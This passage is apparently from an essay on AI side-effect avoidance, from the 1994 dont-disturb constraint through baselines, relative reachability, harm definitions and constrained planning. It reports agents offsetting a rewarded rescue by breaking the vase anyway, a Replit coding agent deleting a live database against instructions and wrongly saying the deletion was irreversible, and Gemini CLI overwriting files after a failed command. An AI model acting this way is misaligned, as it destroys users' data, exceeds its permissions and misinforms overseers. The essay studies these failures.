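| Belt running, agent takes the dish away | It stays uneaten | No | Yes |

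While the belt is stopped, only the agent can change anything, so doing nothing would leave the world in its starting state and the two baselines always agree. They disagree once the customer can act. In the experiment the belt was running, and agents with the starting-state baseline took the customer's dish away under two of the three ways of measuring change. Under the third, the penalty was always at its maximum and so had no influence. Agents with the inaction baseline left the dish alone.

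The 1994 definition has the same fault, which Weld and Etzioni avoided only by assuming that nobody but the agent changes the world. Suppose a dont-disturb constraint protects the condition "the dish is uneaten", and the state descriptions include what the customer does. The agent then violates the constraint if it walks past the dish, letting the customer eat it, and satisfies the constraint if it takes the dish away. Similarly, the tape constraint would make a softbot stop a user from deleting his own draft. Nobody in this case asked for such vigilance, which Weld and Etzioni had expected users to hate.

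Measuring against inaction has a different flaw. In another test, a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so it counts as a departure from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. Several versions of the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. A softbot with the same fault would save a file from a nightly purge, as ordered, and then delete it.

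They therefore favour a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent has no reason to put it back. The comparison has to include later effects, because a vase placed on the belt breaks only some steps later. With this baseline, every version of the agent behaved well in both tests.

But doing nothing can also cause harm. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means a crash. An agent whose actions are compared with doing nothing therefore loses no reward for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing its actions with following the road instead, but they admit that such a default is hard to define for tasks in general.

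They also dealt with the size of a harm, which dont-disturb ignores. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

> d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all states, s is the current state and s′ is the baseline. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. Suppose a world consists of three vases, each intact or broken, so it has eight possible states. With all three intact, the agent can reach all eight. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. Breaking all three leaves only one, so the penalty is 7/8 = 0.875.

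The penalty grows with the damage, and nobody had to list vases as valuable. But breaking the first vase adds a larger penalty than breaking the other two combined, and few owners would value them that way. The formula also gives every state equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues tested it only in grid worlds, using a perfect simulator to determine what would happen if the agent did nothing, and they say the exact version is intractable for anything more complex.

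### Harms that nobody listed

Relative reachability protects only the agent's own options. As Klassen and colleagues point out, a tall robot that puts something on a high shelf can still reach it, but shorter agents can't. Their planner can instead protect what other agents are able to do. They call incomplete objectives an apparently overlooked topic in classical planning, but their reference list doesn't include the 1994 paper, which was about that topic. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) said that recent work had concentrated on MDPs and named only two exceptions, both from the same group. It presented the problem to planning researchers as a challenge, 28 years after Weld and Etzioni had done so.

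A plan has a "goal side effect" on another agent if that agent could have reached some goal before the plan but can't afterwards. The designer lists the goals that other agents might have and gives each a weight. The planner then looks for the plan that minimises the total weight of the goals it makes unreachable. If each weight is the probability that someone will want that goal next, this minimises the chance that the plan stops the next agent from reaching its goal.

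In their main example, the truck leaks oil that animals cannot cross. The designer lists three goals the animals may have. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. An ordinary plan changed 17 facts and blocked all three goals. Minimising the number of changed facts, the method described earlier, reduced that to 13 but still blocked all three. When the planner used the list of goals, its plan blocked only one. In another of their test problems, minimising changed facts blocked a goal that ordinary planning had left achievable.

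So the number of changed facts is a poor guide to harm. Planning to protect goals is also slow, taking 14 to 97 seconds, and somebody still has to list the goals instead of the conditions. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that a robot protecting the listed goals might disrupt others. They also assume that the other agents wait until the plan is finished, so their planner would not help in the sushi restaurant.

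Another way to deal with an incomplete list is to ask the user. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, have a robot sort the features of its world into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. It leaves the last group alone until the user gives permission. This reverses the 1994 default, under which an agent may change anything that no constraint mentions. The paper does not cite Weld and Etzioni either.

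In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in the far corner of a building. It can walk across a carpet and dirty it, or move one of two boxes and open a door. At first it has no permission to do any of this, so it has no safe route. If the user allows it to dirty the carpet, it can take that route. If she rules out both the carpet and the door, the robot reports that it can't do the job safely. Doing nothing counts as success under dont-disturb, but this definition also requires the robot to reach its goal, so staying still isn't a safe policy.

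The robot tries to ask as few questions as it can. Suppose a softbot can free disk space only by stopping a running job and then deleting either of two caches. There is a 50 per cent chance that the user will let it stop the job, and a 60 per cent chance for each cache. Starting with the caches, where a yes is more likely, takes 2.24 questions on average. Starting with the job takes fewer:

> 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7

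When asked about the job, the user refuses half the time, and the softbot can then stop asking because every plan needs that permission. If the user agrees, the softbot asks about one cache, and asks about the other only if the user refuses the first. The probabilities and averages come from one of the paper's examples, about a robot and a switch.

Working out the best order of questions for every case quickly becomes impractical. Zhang and colleagues instead score each question by how much it is likely to help find a safe plan or prove that none exists. In simulated rooms with up to 14 carpets, this method took nearly as few questions as the best possible order. Computing that order took 41 seconds per question in the largest rooms. The method suits an office assistant because a person can answer "may I delete this cache?" far more easily than she can write a theory of harm. But like the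 1994 paper, it assumes a static world, in which features change only when the robot changes them.

Users sometimes don't know what to forbid until they have seen it. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that speeds through puddles. A passenger may tolerate this occasionally, but not if the car keeps splashing pedestrians. The harm depends on the whole journey, so checking one state at a time misses it unless the state includes the number of splashes so far.

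Their agent collects examples of whole journeys, labelled by the severity of their side effects, and learns a small automaton that predicts that severity. It then plans again, giving up no more than a set amount of performance to keep the harm below a limit. The drawback is that the agent can't learn until someone has been splashed or has supplied a record of earlier splashes. A designer also has to supply the features it learns from, such as puddles and nearby pedestrians.

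### When is a person worse off?

All of these methods count changes to the world, but a change may leave everyone better off. Philosophers have tried to define harm to a person directly but have not agreed on a definition. One of them, Ben Bradley, called the notion a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offered a formal definition of harm with autonomous systems in mind. Under their definition, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome whose utility for that person is below a default utility. They determine causes using a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Roughly, an event causes an outcome if a different event would have led to a different outcome while some other facts stayed as they actually were.

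Holding facts fixed helps with a case where simpler definitions fail. A military drone has to choose between a refugee camp and a camp of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees, and it bombs the refugees by mistake. If it had done nothing, the rebels would have killed them anyway, so the outcome is no different from that of inaction. Yet the drone surely harmed them. In the causal model, one can hold fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody, since the bomb came first. With that fact fixed, the refugees would have lived without the bomb, so the bombing caused their deaths.

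Dont-disturb gives the right answer in this case without any causal model. "This person is alive" was true of each refugee at the start, and the bomb makes it false. The starting state is a better reference for the drone case but a worse one for the sushi case, which suggests that no simple choice of reference state works in every case.

Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of default open. In their example, a medical system overlooks an operable brain tumour and the patient dies. The family compares his death with what a human doctor would probably have achieved. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate than doctors overall, so the family should compare his death only with outcomes possible under the policy of using it. Beckers and colleagues say the two sides disagree about the default, and they consider it an advantage that the definition makes this explicit. That is more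 useful to a court than to a softbot, which has to act before anybody has settled which default applies.

Richens, Beard and Thompson object in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) that this definition is too permissive. In their view, a harmful action must cause a bad outcome, but causing one isn't enough. They complain that Beckers and colleagues allow a free choice of which circumstances to hold fixed, and count an action as harmful if any one choice yields harm. A stricter version of the definition removes this freedom, but they find that it still takes the greatest harm over all possible default actions. For example, a softbot that could have backed up a user's file, but wasn't told to, might count as harming him when his disk fails.

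Their own definition uses a single default action. The harm is how much better off the person would have been under that action, averaged over what might have happened, with gains counted as zero. Suppose a softbot deletes a file worth 10 units, and the default is to leave it alone. If there was a 30 per cent chance that a failing disk would have destroyed the file anyway, the harm is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Unlike dont-disturb, this definition gives degrees of harm and allows for uncertainty. But on a simple comparison, the refugees are no worse off than if the drone had held fire, so the definition needs an addition to handle that case. Both accounts also require a utility for each outcome, which Weld and Etzioni had designed their constraints to avoid.

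### Limits and laws

Most research on learning agents limits only harm that a designer has already specified. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach, in which the agent seeks the policy π with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost J_c(π) is at most a limit d. If the cost is 1 for entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, d in effect caps the probability of failure. A designer can therefore state an acceptable level of risk, which neither dont-disturb nor Friday's bans allowed.

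This approach also makes it easier to choose weights. Many algorithms give the cost a price, λ, and adjust it as the agent learns:

> λ ← λ + α(J_c(π) − d)

The penalty rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent stays below it, and α sets the size of each adjustment. The designer has to decide how many lost files are tolerable, but not how many units of reward a file is worth. A limit on the average still permits some violations. Kushwaha and colleagues report that constraints that must hold at every step, such as dont-disturb, are much harder for a learning agent, and that designers often enforce them with a separate safety filter.

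Classical planners can handle strict bans more directly. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies plans in which a listed condition must stay false throughout. The planner learns from its search which states inevitably lead to the forbidden condition, so it can abandon plans that reach those states early. In a large experiment, this often worked better than discarding forbidden states only when the search reached them.

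The most elaborate rules come from law. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* describes a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The centre cell is off limits unless a sign has turned green. The rules are written in a logic that allows exceptions and second duties that apply when the robot has broken the first. If the cube is already in the forbidden cell, the robot must move it out. Dont-disturb has no exceptions and no duty that applies after a violation.

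Each version of the robot made 400 runs. The version that discarded plans it predicted to be illegal kept the cube out of forbidden cells in 64.7 per cent of them, 5.9 times as often as a version without the law. Most of its failures came from poor perception. It estimated the cube's position from camera images, with an average error of 3.1 centimetres on cells 13.3 centimetres wide. Given the true position, it obeyed the law in 93 per cent of runs. Adding a 4-centimetre safety margin to the estimates raised the figure to 88.7 per cent, and the robot also completed more of its tasks. Perception errors also produced false alarms. The robot concluded 129 times that it had to move the cube out of the centre, but the cube wasn't there in 68 of those cases.

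Even a rule this simple had several meanings. "Not in the centre cell" could apply to the middle of the cube or to any part of it, and to the cube's whole path or only to the places where it comes to rest. The same runs complied with the rule 65.5 per cent of the time on the strictest reading and 97.8 per cent on the loosest. Robot constitutions in plain English leave such choices to a language model, while in a formal system an engineer has to make them, probably without realising that the drafter of the rule left them open. As in 1994, checking the rule took little computing time. Legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning took 12.5 seconds per action.

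### Two cases of lost data

In July 2025, two users of coding agents (language models that write programs and run commands) publicly described losses much like the one in the 1994 disk scenario. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, reported on X that an agent made by Replit had deleted his live database after he told it to make no changes. The agent told him that he couldn't undo the deletion, but he tried a rollback and it worked.

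Whether a dont-disturb constraint would have helped depends on its wording. The condition "record r is in the live database" would have covered every record and forbidden the deletion. A condition modelled on the tape constraint, "r is in the live database or in a backup", would have allowed it, because a recoverable copy evidently existed. Lemkin's instruction was stricter than either, but he gave it in English to a language model, and no separate program checked the agent's commands against it before they ran. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones, which puts the protection outside the agent.

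The other user, Anuraag Gupta, had asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. By his analysis, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file to the folder's name, so each move overwrote the file before it.

A dont-disturb constraint on Gupta's files would have applied, and the moves would have violated it. But the 1994 planner might still have approved them. If it had the same false information that the folder existed, it would have predicted that every file would arrive safely, and `violation` would have found no conflict. Listing the directory before the first move would have shown that the folder was missing.
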